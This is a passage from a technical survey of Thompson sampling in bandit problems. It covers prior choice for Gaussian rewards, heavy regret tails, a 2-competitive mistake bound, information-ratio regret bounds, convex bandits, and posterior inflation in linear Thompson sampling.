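With success-or-failure rewards and a uniform prior, a few bad results cannot make the posterior very narrow, but they can when the variance of the rewards is unknown as well as the mean. Honda and Takemura (2013) study this case for normally distributed rewards in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*. They give each arm a prior proportional to (σ²)^(−1−a), where σ² is the variance and a larger a puts more weight on small variances.

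| a | Prior | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Uniform on the variance | Reaches the lower bound for this model |
| −1/2 | Uniform on the standard deviation | Reaches the lower bound |
| 0 | Reference prior | Misses the lower bound on some problems |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys prior | Grows as a power of T |

Statisticians often use the reference and Jeffreys priors to express ignorance, but here they make the learner overconfident. Both fail even on an easier problem in which the inferior arm's reward distribution is known in advance.

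The problem arises when the first n rewards from the best arm are low and very close together. The learner then estimates a small variance and assigns almost all its probability to a low mean. Let s be the sum of the squared deviations of these rewards from their average. As s approaches zero, the probability of a value below s shrinks like s^((n−1)/2), while the expected wait before the learner tries the arm again grows like s^(−(n−1)/2−a). Their product is s^(−a), so the effect of very small values of s depends on a. If a is negative, each halving of s adds less to the expected wait than the one before, as longer runs of failures did in the earlier example. If a is zero, each halving adds the same amount. If a is positive, each halving adds more than the one before, and only the length of the experiment limits the loss.

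Honda and Takemura note that Korda and colleagues proved the Jeffreys prior optimal for a broad class of models with one unknown parameter per arm, including success-or-failure rewards. In the Gaussian problem, its high expected regret comes from enormous losses in a small share of runs, and the learner does well in the rest. Honda and Takemura therefore call such priors "risky" but not necessarily bad. A user who cares about the typical run might accept one, but it would be a poor choice for someone who cares about the average loss.

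### Rare runs with very large regret

Rare large losses also occur when the prior is suitable and the average regret is as low as possible. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling. It proves that, for Gaussian rewards with known variance, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. This rate leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

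Suppose the best arm's early results make it look like an arm with a lower average z, below the second-best arm's μ₂. An algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins bound will then pull it only about log T/d(z, μ₂) times, because an arm that bad deserves no more exploration. The probability that the best arm keeps looking so bad for that many pulls is about

T^(−d(z, μ⋆)/d(z, μ₂)).

For Gaussian rewards, the ratio in the exponent approaches 1 as z falls, so a loss proportional to T has a probability of about 1/T. The algorithm keeps its average regret low by rarely pulling arms that look bad, which is also why it takes so long to correct its estimate when one of them is good. Overestimating an inferior arm is much less dangerous, because the algorithm keeps pulling that arm and soon corrects the estimate.

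Success-or-failure rewards are safer because an arm cannot look worse than one that always fails. The smallest ratio is then log(1 − μ⋆)/log(1 − μ₂), which is 1.32 for success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. It falls to 1.03 for 0.6 and 0.59, so arms with similar success rates are almost as risky as Gaussian arms. Fan and Glynn prove that these exponents are exact for KL-UCB, a form of UCB that computes its bonus from d. For Thompson sampling, their results show only that the exponent is between 1 and this ratio.

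Suppose the better arm succeeds 60% of the time but starts with a run of failures, while the other arm's draws stay at 0.5. Until the better arm succeeds, the learner takes an average of 2 rounds to pull it for the first time, another 4 to pull it again, then 8, and so on. Twelve straight failures take about 8,200 rounds, almost all of them spent on the worse arm, for an expected loss of about 820 successes compared with always pulling the better arm. The probability of such a start is 0.4^12, or about 1 in 60,000. A simulation with a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss it, so the average performance would look excellent.

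In a clinical trial, a run with very large regret could give the worse treatment to many patients. Panda and Agrawal (2026) use this example in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* to argue for studying the whole distribution of regret. They prove that Fan and Glynn's lower bound on the probability of large regret holds for general classes of rewards, and that a UCB algorithm matches it when rewards take finitely many values. Fan and Glynn also show that if a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of regret above x falls about as fast as x^(−(1+b)) or faster. Doubling exploration roughly doubles the average regret, but reduces this probability from the order of 1/x to 1/x².

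### At most twice the mistakes of the best policy

All the bounds above compare the learner with someone who knows the best arm from the start. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, July 2026) instead compares it with the best policy that starts from the same prior and also has to learn by trial. The paper proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes (pulls of an arm other than the best), on average over the prior, as any other policy. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two arms. An early version of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 found the general proof.

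The theorem requires the arms to be independent under the prior, and each arm may change only when the learner pulls it. It holds for any number of rounds, with no hidden constant, and also when later mistakes count for less. Thompson sampling stays within the factor of two even though it ignores the number of rounds remaining, which the best policy can use.

The result is easy to check when one patient is left. In the earlier example of six results, choosing treatment A is wrong with probability 2/7, and Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 20/49, which is 1.43 times as high. In general, if A is better with probability P ≥ 1/2, the ratio of these two error probabilities is 2P. This ratio approaches 2 as P approaches 1, so no factor smaller than 2 could hold for every prior.

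The factor of two applies to the probability of a mistake, but not to regret, which also depends on how much worse the chosen arm is. Suppose arm A succeeds half the time, and arm B has a success rate that is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0. In a single round, each arm is equally likely to be a mistake. Choosing A has an expected regret of 0.005, but Thompson sampling chooses B half the time and has an expected regret of 0.1275, about 25 times as much.

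The proof works by induction on the number of rounds left. Let qᵢ be the posterior probability that arm i is best, so that Thompson sampling makes a mistake in the next round with probability 1 − Σqᵢ². Sellke and Valiant show that over n + 1 rounds, the best policy's expected number of mistakes is at least half this probability plus the expected number it would make over n rounds after seeing one free result from an arm chosen with probabilities qᵢ. Doubling this inequality and comparing it with Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes, one round at a time, gives the factor of two.

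The proof of the inequality compares any policy that starts by pulling some arm a with a copy that has one result from arm i stored in advance, without pulling it. The copy pulls a and then follows the original's choices. When the original first chooses arm i, the copy uses its stored result instead of pulling the arm. If that never happens, the copy stops one pull early. In both cases the copy skips exactly one of the original's pulls, and it gains whenever that pull would have been a mistake.

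We now choose i as Thompson sampling would, by drawing an imaginary world from the posterior and taking its best arm. The skipped pull must be a mistake at least half as often as the real and imaginary worlds disagree about which arm is best. By symmetry, in half of these disagreements the imaginary world's best arm is better in its own world than the real world's best arm is in the real one. If the skipped pull was still of the real best arm in such a case, we swap every arm that the original policy never pulled between the two worlds. The imaginary world's best arm is then the best arm in the real world, so the skipped pull becomes a mistake. The policy has seen nothing of the swapped arms, so the new pair of worlds is exactly as likely as the old one. Each case in which the skipped pull was of the best arm therefore has its own equally likely counterpart in which it is a mistake.

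The swap is possible only because the arms are independent. If one arm's results carried information about another, the policy would learn about arms it never pulled, and the two pairs of worlds would no longer be equally likely.

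## Bayesian regret bounds and the information ratio

In most problems with many actions, the actions are related. A patient's response to 40 mg of a drug is evidence about the response to 50 mg, and adverts that share a picture tend to succeed or fail together. The swapping argument above fails in such problems, as do the proofs that follow each arm's posterior separately. Bayesian regret is easier to bound because it is averaged over the prior, so we can use probability matching, which holds even when the actions are related.

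### An upper bound that the learner never computes

Write aₜ for the action the learner takes in round t, a⋆ for the best action, and μ(a) for the true average reward of action a. Given the history, aₜ and a⋆ have the same distribution. Now take any function Uₜ that gives each action a number and depends only on the history. Its expected value must be the same at both actions:

E[Uₜ(aₜ) | history] = E[Uₜ(a⋆) | history].

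In the example with six results, the UCB scores are 1.74 for treatment A and 1.89 for B. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 5/7, so the expected score of the chosen treatment is 5/7 · 1.74 + 2/7 · 1.89 = 1.78. The expected score of the better treatment is also 1.78, because A is the better one with probability 5/7.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, used this identity to split the regret of each round into two parts:

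E[μ(a⋆) − μ(aₜ)] = E[Uₜ(aₜ) − μ(aₜ)] + E[μ(a⋆) − Uₜ(a⋆)].

If Uₜ is an upper confidence bound, the first part is the gap between the bound and the true average of the action the learner took, and it shrinks as the learner repeats that action. The second part is rarely positive, because the best action's true average seldom exceeds its upper bound. UCB's regret satisfies the same formula with "at most" in place of "equals", because UCB picks the action with the highest score. But UCB's guarantee depends on the particular scores it uses, while the formula for Thompson sampling holds for every Uₜ. The analyst can therefore pick whichever bound gives the best result, and the learner never has to compute it. The proofs for MDPs, where the learner draws a whole model at once, rely on the same formula.

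For N actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a UCB proof now carries over almost unchanged. Let Uₜ be an action's observed average plus √((2 + 6 log T)/n) after n pulls, and let a lower bound sit the same distance below the average. The true averages fall outside these intervals so rarely that such failures add at most N to the regret over the whole run. In all other cases, the interval's width at the chosen action limits the first part. The widths for one action shrink like 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, so n pulls add up to the order of √n. The pulls of all actions total T, so these square roots sum to at most √(NT). For T > N, the result is

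Bayesian regret ≤ 2N + 4√(NT(2 + 6 log T)),

whatever the prior and however the actions are related. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 9,600, barely less than the 10,000 that any learner could lose. Bubeck and Liu combined the same identity with tighter confidence bounds to prove their bound of 14√(NT), here about 4,400.

### When one action is evidence about another

Bounds that grow with N are of little use to a shop with thousands of adverts. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If ten features describe 1,000 adverts, the shop has to learn ten weights instead of 1,000 click rates. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the current estimate. Each result shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction of the advert shown, which also narrows the interval for every other advert whose features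 are not at right angles to it. Russo and Van Roy put these intervals into their formula and obtained a Bayesian regret bound of order d√T · log T. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite. No algorithm can do better than order d√T in general.

Thompson sampling has a practical advantage in not having to compute Uₜ. If the available actions form a polytope (a region with flat faces), finding the action with the highest linear UCB score is NP-hard, while Thompson sampling only has to maximise a linear function. In a simulation with ten weights, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy found an average regret of 97.5 for Thompson sampling and of 199 and 340 for two published UCB algorithms. A third UCB algorithm, whose bonus they tuned on the same simulation, did better than Thompson sampling, with a regret of 69, so the published algorithms did worse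 because their confidence bounds were too loose.

For nonlinear rewards, the same paper introduces the eluder dimension. An action depends on a list of earlier actions if any two reward functions in the class that nearly agree on the list must also nearly agree on that action. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on those before it. For linear rewards with exact agreement, it equals d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors. With a tolerance of ε, it is at most of order d · log(1/ε).

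The general regret bound is of order √(eluder dimension × Kolmogorov dimension × T log T). The Kolmogorov dimension measures how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation gets finer. For linear rewards, this dimension is at most of order d, and the regret bound is again of order d√T · log T.

The eluder dimension can be large even when prediction is easy. Suppose one of n actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A failure rules out only the action tried, so the eluder dimension is n, and Thompson sampling with a uniform prior makes (n − 1)/2 wrong choices on average. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from labelled examples, is only 1. Predicting zero for every action is wrong for only one action in n, the one the learner needs to find.

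### Regret in exchange for information

A second line of proof drops confidence bounds and counts what the learner finds out. It measures uncertainty about the best action by its entropy,

H(a⋆) = −Σ p(a) · log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that action a is best. (This H is unrelated to the horizon.) Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and log N when all N actions are equally likely to be best. Let Iₜ be the amount by which the learner expects the result of round t to reduce this entropy. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, define the information ratio as

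Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / Iₜ.

The 2017 paper *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* describes this ratio as roughly the "cost-per-bit" of information about the best action. If the ratio is small, the learner's expected regret in a round can be large only if it expects to learn a lot about the best action.

Suppose Γₜ never exceeds some number Γ. The expected regret in round t is then at most √(Γ · Iₜ). By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the total over T rounds is at most √(Γ · T · ΣE[Iₜ]). By the chain rule of information theory, the gains from successive rounds add up to the information that the whole history gives about a⋆. That is the initial entropy minus whatever entropy remains on average at the end, and the remainder cannot be negative. So the gains total at most H(a⋆), and

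Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · H(a⋆) · T).

The argument so far works for any algorithm, including information-directed sampling, which chooses actions to make the ratio small. We first use probability matching when we bound Γ for Thompson sampling.

Let g(a) be the amount by which the expected reward of action a would rise if the learner found out that a is best. The best action is a with probability p(a), and the learner also picks a with probability p(a), so the expected regret is Σ p(a) · g(a). The information gain is an average over pairs of actions: one that the learner takes and one that might be best. Each pair contributes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distribution the learner would expect if it knew the best action and the one it expects now. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of g in the mean of a reward between 0 and 1 requires a divergence of at least 2g². If we keep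 only the pairs in which both actions are the same, we get

Iₜ ≥ 2 Σ p(a)² · g(a)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ p(a) · g(a))² ≤ N · Σ p(a)² · g(a)², and hence Γ ≤ N/2.

The bound for linear rewards also uses the discarded pairs. All the pairs together form an N × N matrix whose entry for a and b is √(p(a)p(b)) times the change in a's expected reward on learning that b is best. The diagonal sums to the expected regret, and the information gain is at least twice the sum of all squared entries. For any matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of squared entries, so Γ is at most half the rank. With linear rewards, each entry is a scaled inner product of a's d features and the changes in the d expected weights on learning that b is best. The rank is therefore at most d, and Γ ≤ d/2.

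The table applies these results to ten actions and 10,000 rounds, with each action equally likely to be best, so H(a⋆) = log 10 = 2.30.

| What the learner sees | Bound on Γ | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen action; actions unrelated | N/2 = 5 | 339 |
| Reward of the chosen action; linear with d = 3 | d/2 = 1.5 | 186 |
| Rewards of all actions | 1/2 | 107 |

Prior knowledge reduces the bound by lowering the entropy. If one of ten unrelated arms has probability 0.9 of being best and the other nine share the remaining 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.54 and the bound falls from 339 to about 165. Bubeck and Liu's bound is 4,400 under either prior. It grows more slowly with N, since √(N · log N · T/2) has an extra factor of √(log N), but its constant is so large that it is the smaller bound only when N exceeds e^392.

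The ratio also shows how much the regret bound improves with more detailed feedback. Suppose a firm funds 5 of 20 projects in each round, and its reward is their average return. If the firm sees only the average, the linear result gives Γ ≤ 10 and a regret bound of about 982 over 10,000 rounds. If it sees the return of each funded project, and the projects' returns are independent given the history, Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ ≤ d/(2m²), where m is the number of projects funded out of d. In this example d/(2m²) is 0.4, so the regret bound falls to about 196.

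### Too many actions to identify the best one

The entropy bound gives no useful limit on regret when actions are continuous. Suppose the best dose of a drug is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 mg. If the doctor can choose doses in steps of 1 mg, the entropy of the best dose is about 4.6. With steps of 0.001 mg it is about 11.5, and it grows without limit as the steps shrink. The regret bound grows too, even though a doctor who misses the best dose by a thousandth of a milligram loses almost nothing.

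Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, solve this with an idea from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information an approximate description requires. They divide the hypotheses into K groups, such that acting on one hypothesis when another in its group is true loses at most ε per round. They then compare Thompson sampling with an imaginary learner that tries to find only the right group. In each round, the imaginary learner's regret is at most ε below that of Thompson sampling, and it gains no more information about the group. This gives

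Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · log K · T) + εT,

where Γ is now the information ratio of the imaginary learner. The real learner still runs ordinary Thompson sampling, and ε appears only in the proof.

For linear rewards with actions and weights of length at most 1, K is at most (1/ε + 1)^d and Γ is still at most d/2. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.07, the learner needs at most 27 units of information about the group. The first term is then about 1,170 and the second is 700, for a bound of about 1,870 however many actions there are. Dong and Van Roy derive the general form

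d√(T · log(3 + 3√(2T)/d)),

which exceeds the unavoidable d√T by only about √(log T). For a moderate number of actions the entropy bound is still better. With 1,000 actions and the same ten features, it gives about 590.

The paper also covers logistic bandits, in which an S-shaped curve turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. As the curve gets steeper, rewards become almost deterministic and should be easier to learn from, yet earlier bounds grew without limit. Dong and Van Roy's bound falls towards 2d√(T log 3) as the curve gets steeper, but it depends on a conjecture about the information ratio that they supported only with computations.

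Their proof assumed finite sets of hypotheses and actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. For each group, the imaginary learner needs a representative action that keeps both its regret and its information gain within the required limits. A single action may not satisfy both, but the paper proves that a random choice between two suitable actions always can, even when the group contains a continuum of actions. If the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions, log K becomes the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the action space, and the last term becomes LεT. This step deals only with the entropy, so each new type of problem still needs its own bound on Γ.

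### Convex losses, where Thompson sampling can fail

In a convex bandit, the learner picks a point in a region and pays a loss that is a convex, bowl-shaped function of that point. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, gives pricing as an example. A retailer loses money if its price is too low or so high that it drives customers away, and it sees only a noisy result for the price it set. In one dimension, *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) proved a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for a modified form of Thompson sampling. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, proved the same rate for unmodified Thompson sampling, but also showed that it can fail catastrophically in high dimensions.

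A simple example shows how this can happen. Let the region be a cube in d dimensions, with coordinates between 0 and 1. One corner v is best, every corner is equally likely to be v, and the loss at a point x is

1/2 + 1/2 · maxᵢ |xᵢ − vᵢ|.

This function is convex and equals 1/2 at v and 1 at every other corner. Thompson sampling draws a corner, assumes it is v, and plays it. If the guess is wrong, the loss is 1 and the learner rules out only that corner. In 20 dimensions there are about a million corners, so after 10,000 rounds the learner has less than a 1% chance of having found v, and its expected regret is almost 5,000.

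Without noise, the learner can find v with 20 tests, one for each coordinate, at a total regret of at most 10. To test the first coordinate, it sets that coordinate to 0 and all the others to 1/2. The loss is then 3/4 if v's first coordinate is 0 and 1 if it is 1. Thompson sampling never runs these tests because it takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis, and these are not best under any. The prior in this example is correct and the posterior is exact, so better inference would not help.

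The failure requires many losses whose best points reveal almost nothing about one another, which ridge losses do not allow. A ridge loss is an unknown convex function of one weighted sum of the action's coordinates, with unknown weights. Bakhtiari and colleagues proved that when this function never decreases, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is of order d^2.5 · √T, up to logarithms. They suspected that the condition was unnecessary. The condition excludes many natural problems, such as choosing a mixture of drugs whose combined strength can be too low or too high.

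Li (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits*, confirmed their guess with a bound of order d^4.5 · √T for every prior. If one ridge loss is uninformative about the others, convexity forces the others' best points into two thin bands, one on each side of the first loss's best point along its direction. Li uses linear algebra to show that at most 3(d + 1)² − (d + 1) − 1 losses can all be related to one another in this way. In 20 dimensions the limit is 1,301, compared with about a million in the cube example.

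The result settles how regret grows, but its constants are very large. Even with d = 2, Li's explicit bound falls below one unit of loss per round only after more than 10^17 rounds. It is not known whether the lower power of d also holds for general convex curves. Li notes that a different algorithm already achieves worst-case regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, on ridge losses.

For general convex losses, the best known regret bound for any algorithm is of order d^1.5 · √T, up to logarithmic factors. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the standard information-ratio method cannot improve this bound.

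### From the average to a single problem

A small Bayesian regret limits how often the learner meets a problem on which it does badly. By Markov's inequality, a problem drawn from the prior has at most a 10% chance of having an expected regret above ten times the Bayesian regret. With ten unrelated arms, each equally likely to be the best, a problem therefore has at least a 90% chance of having an expected regret below about 3,400 over 10,000 rounds.

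Regret on a particular problem can be much higher than the average that the bound limits. For the doctor in the first section, whose new drug was almost certainly worse, the entropy of the best treatment is only about 0.000125. With Γ ≤ 1, the bound over 10,000 patients is 1.1 lost cures. Thompson sampling loses thousands of cures on average when the new drug is better, but the bound holds because that case is so rare.

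Russo and Van Roy show that when the learner's prior is wrong, the average regret is at most the bound under that prior multiplied by the largest ratio between a problem's true probability and the probability the learner gave it. Suppose the learner gives one arm a 0.9 chance of being best, but all ten arms are in fact equally likely to be best, and the prior is otherwise right. Each of the other nine arms is nine times as likely to be best as the learner believed, so the bound rises from 165 to about 1,490. That is more than four times the 339 that a uniform prior would have given. If the prior rules out a problem that can occur, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

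In some symmetric problems, the regret averaged over the prior equals the worst-case regret. For example, if the weights of a linear bandit are equally likely to point in any direction and the actions fill a ball, Thompson sampling has the same regret for every direction. Without such symmetry, a Bayesian bound does not guarantee the same regret on each fixed problem. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) point out in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that the only worst-case bound then known for the linear rule was larger than the Bayesian bound by a factor of √d, and applied only to a version that samples from a distribution wider than the posterior. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) note in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* that without this widening, the rule's regret grows in proportion to T on some linear problems.

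## Worst-case guarantees when actions share structure

Thompson sampling does almost as well in the worst case as on average when actions are unrelated, but when they are related, the unmodified algorithm can keep choosing a poor action for longer than any real experiment lasts.

### Linear Thompson sampling

Write the d features of an action in a linear bandit as a vector x, and the unknown weights as a fixed vector θ⋆. The action's average reward is then x · θ⋆. The learner estimates the weights by least squares, with a small correction that pulls the estimate towards zero. If it has taken actions xₛ and received rewards rₛ, it computes

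V = I + Σ xₛxₛᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ rₛxₛ,

where I is the identity matrix. V records how much data the learner has in each direction, and its uncertainty about an action x is s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). Suppose a firm has shown an advert that has only the first feature 99 times, and one that has only the second feature 3 times. Then s is 0.1 for the first advert and 0.5 for the second.

Linear Thompson sampling draws

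θ̃ = θ̂ + V^(−1/2) z,

where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and takes the action with the highest x · θ̃. The drawn reward of an action x therefore has mean x · θ̂ and standard deviation s(x). This is an exact posterior draw if the prior and the noise are both normal with variance 1. The learner can use the same formula for other kinds of noise.

### Why the average-case proof breaks down

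Let J(θ) be the highest average reward that any action would give if the weights were θ. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, split the regret of a round in which the learner takes action x into two parts:

[J(θ⋆) − J(θ̃)] + [x · θ̃ − x · θ⋆].

The second bracket is the error in the drawn reward of the chosen action. This error is easy to bound because each result makes the learner more certain about the action it took. Whatever actions the learner takes, the squares of s(x) add up to at most 2d log(1 + T) over T rounds.

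The first bracket is positive when the drawn weights predict a lower reward than the best action's true reward. UCB keeps it at or below zero by acting on the most favourable plausible weights. In the Bayesian analysis it averages zero, because θ̃ and θ⋆ have the same distribution given the history. When θ⋆ is fixed, neither argument applies to Thompson sampling. If θ̂ underestimates the best action, the bracket can stay positive round after round. The learner may then keep taking a worse action, estimating that action's reward very accurately but never correcting its estimate for the best one.

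The possible error in an action's estimated reward grows with the number of features, d. With high probability, every action's true reward is within β · s(x) of its estimate, where β grows like √(d log T). A draw is optimistic if J(θ̃) is at least J(θ⋆). In the worst case, this happens only if the best action's drawn reward is at least β standard deviations above its mean. With 100 features, β is about 10 even without the logarithm, and the probability of such a draw is about 1 in 10²³.

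### Widening the draws

In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2014) solved this with posterior inflation, which multiplies the standard deviation of every draw by a factor of order √(d log T). If β is 10 and the learner multiplies the standard deviation by 10, the best action's draw only has to land one standard deviation or more above its mean, which happens 16% of the time.

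Abeille and Lazaric's proof shows why occasional optimism is enough. J is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex, and its slope at any θ is the action that is best for θ. Suppose an earlier draw θ′ was optimistic and led the learner to take action x′. For a later draw θ̃,

J(θ⋆) − J(θ̃) ≤ J(θ′) − J(θ̃) ≤ x′ · (θ′ − θ̃).

The right-hand side is small if the learner is fairly certain about x′, which it has already tried. Each optimistic round therefore limits the loss in the pessimistic rounds that follow it. If a draw is optimistic with probability p, the learner waits an average of 1/p rounds for the next optimistic draw.

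Widening also makes the draws less accurate in every direction. Measured in standard deviations, an ordinary draw lies about √d from the estimate, and a widened one lies about β√d away, which is of order d. This raises the regret bound to order d^(3/2) · √T, up to logarithms, compared with d√T for optimism. The bound is therefore larger by a factor of √d, which is 10 with 100 features. For a finite number N of actions, Agrawal and Goyal also prove a bound of order d√(T log N), again up to logarithms. With 1,000 actions, the factor falls from 10 to about 2.6.

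*A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) reaches the same rate with a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. If the learner widens its draws by a factor ι, the regret bound contains the factor

1/√Φ(−β/ι),

where Φ(−y) is the probability that a standard normal number is below −y. With β = 10, this factor is about 2.5 for tenfold widening and about 360 billion for no widening.

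The widened distribution is no longer the posterior. Abeille and Lazaric show that it need not resemble one, because any distribution works if its samples reach far enough in every direction with constant probability and rarely go much further. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) gives widening a Bayesian interpretation. The learner raises the likelihood to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so each result counts as a fraction α of a result. With d = 100 features and α = 1/d, 100 showings of an advert count as one.

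Jaiswal and colleagues prove an upper bound of order d^(3/2) · √T · log T when α is proportional to 1/d. They also prove that with this choice of α, regret is of order d^(3/2) · √T on some problems. The extra √d therefore results from widening this much, and a better proof could not remove it. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) report in *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that the widened rule also explores too much in practice.

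### Actions that teach nothing

The unmodified rule fails most clearly when one action gives no information. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) describes a case with two actions and a uniform prior over N hypotheses. Action 1 gives an average reward of 0.5 under every hypothesis, while action 2 gives 1 under the true hypothesis and at most 0.4 under the others.

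If the learner draws a false hypothesis, it takes action 1. The result is equally likely under all the hypotheses, so the posterior does not change, and the learner has the same 1/N chance of drawing the true one in the next round. Zhang shows that regret is at least

0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T,

which is proportional to T until T is about N. With 10,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 3,160 on average before it first draws the true hypothesis, out of a possible 5,000. The uniform prior looks neutral, but it gives action 2 only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being best. The learner is in the same position as the doctor whose prior almost ruled out the better drug.

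Hamidi and Bayati construct similar traps for linear Thompson sampling with a normal prior. A version of one of them has 300 features, and every true weight is 1. The learner starts with the belief that the weights are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. It has three options:

- It can show no advert, which always gives a reward of 0.
- Advert B has the value −0.1 for each of the first 100 features and 0 for the rest, so its true average reward is −10.
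- Advert C has the same values for the first 100 features and 0.1 for each of the other 200, so its true average reward is 10.

Suppose the learner shows advert B in the first round, which happens with probability 1/4, and the reward is −10. The learner assumes noise of variance 1, so it lowers its estimate for B to −5. Advert C shares the first 100 features, so its estimate also falls to −5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The learner now draws a positive reward for C only about once in 1,300 rounds. In almost all other rounds it shows no advert, so it learns nothing and loses 10. With 1,200 features and values scaled to match, the wait for a positive draw is about 8 billion rounds.

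An optimistic learner whose confidence set contains the true weights would give C a score of at least 10 and show it immediately. Making the draws 17 times as wide (about √300) also works, because the draw for C is then positive 43% of the time.

The true weights in this example are of ordinary size, since their squares sum to 300, exactly the average under the prior. The learner has trouble because of the direction of its error. In d dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. If the best action happens to point along the learner's error, a typical draw makes up for only about 1/√d of that error, so the learner must widen its draws by a factor of about √d to make up for all of it. When the prior and the noise model are both correct, the error itself points in a random direction, so the draws are large enough without widening.

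In another of Hamidi and Bayati's examples, the learner does badly because it assumes the rewards have noise of variance 1 when they have none. It tries each of two features once and then repeats the one with the higher draw. Its estimate of a feature's weight is half the true value after one result and two thirds after two. Because it tends to repeat the feature with the larger weight, its estimates are too high on average. If this happens in many pairs of features, an action that puts a negative value on all of them looks much worse than it is. But the bias is small. By Hamidi and Bayati's formula, it is about 0.6 posterior standard deviations for that action with 100 pairs, and it takes 10,000 pairs to reach 6. This version of the problem therefore matters only in very large models, while the mistaken prior mean does serious damage with a few hundred features.

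Both traps are temporary. The theorem gives regret proportional to T for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d. With few features, the learner soon escapes. For example, if d = 5 and β is about √5, an optimistic draw occurs about once in 80 rounds.

### Action sets without corners or flat faces

For a decade, every worst-case proof for the linear rule relied on frequent optimism and therefore on widening. Abeille and Lazaric had suspected that requiring frequent optimism was too strict, because some pessimistic draws also lead to informative actions. In 2025, Abeille and colleagues used this observation to prove that unmodified linear Thompson sampling has worst-case regret of order d√T · log T if the action set surrounds the origin and its boundary has no corners or flat parts. This matches the best possible rate up to the logarithm.

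A rough calculation illustrates this when the actions form a ball of radius 1. The best action for a draw θ̃ is the unit vector in the same direction, so a sideways error in the draw moves the action sideways. Let L be the length of θ⋆, and let v be the amount of data in some direction at right angles to it. The estimate and the draw each contribute an error with variance of about 1/v in that direction. The action's sideways component is about the combined error divided by L, so each round adds about 2/(vL²) to v. After t rounds, v has grown to about 2√t/L.

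The loss comes from the same sideways movement. On a ball it is about L/2 times the square of the action's sideways component. Adding this up over the d − 1 sideways directions gives a loss of about

(d − 1)/(vL) = (d − 1)/(2√t)

in round t, or about (d − 1)√T in total. No step of this calculation requires an optimistic draw. The learner explores most in the directions it knows least about, and small movements cost little because the ball is curved.

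Hamidi and Bayati's trap has neither property because its three options are isolated. Most changes in the drawn weights leave the action unchanged, and when the action changes, the reward can jump by 10 or more.

The guarantee weakens as the action set gets closer to having corners. For example, the set of vectors for which Σ|xᵢ|^q is at most some constant is a ball when q = 2 and approaches a cube as q grows. For q ≥ 2, the main term of Abeille and colleagues' bound is proportional to q − 1, so at q = 11 it is ten times as large as for the ball. With 100 features, this cancels the whole advantage over widening, apart from constants and logarithms.

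### Giving extra weight to hypotheses with high rewards

Zhang's remedy works for any action set and avoids the extra √d. Feel-good Thompson sampling changes the likelihood so that hypotheses gain weight if they promise a high reward. In each round, the learner multiplies the weight of a hypothesis θ by

exp(−η · (predicted reward − observed reward)² + λ · min(b, J(θ))),

where η sets how strongly prediction errors count, λ sets the strength of the bonus and b caps it. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling with normal noise.

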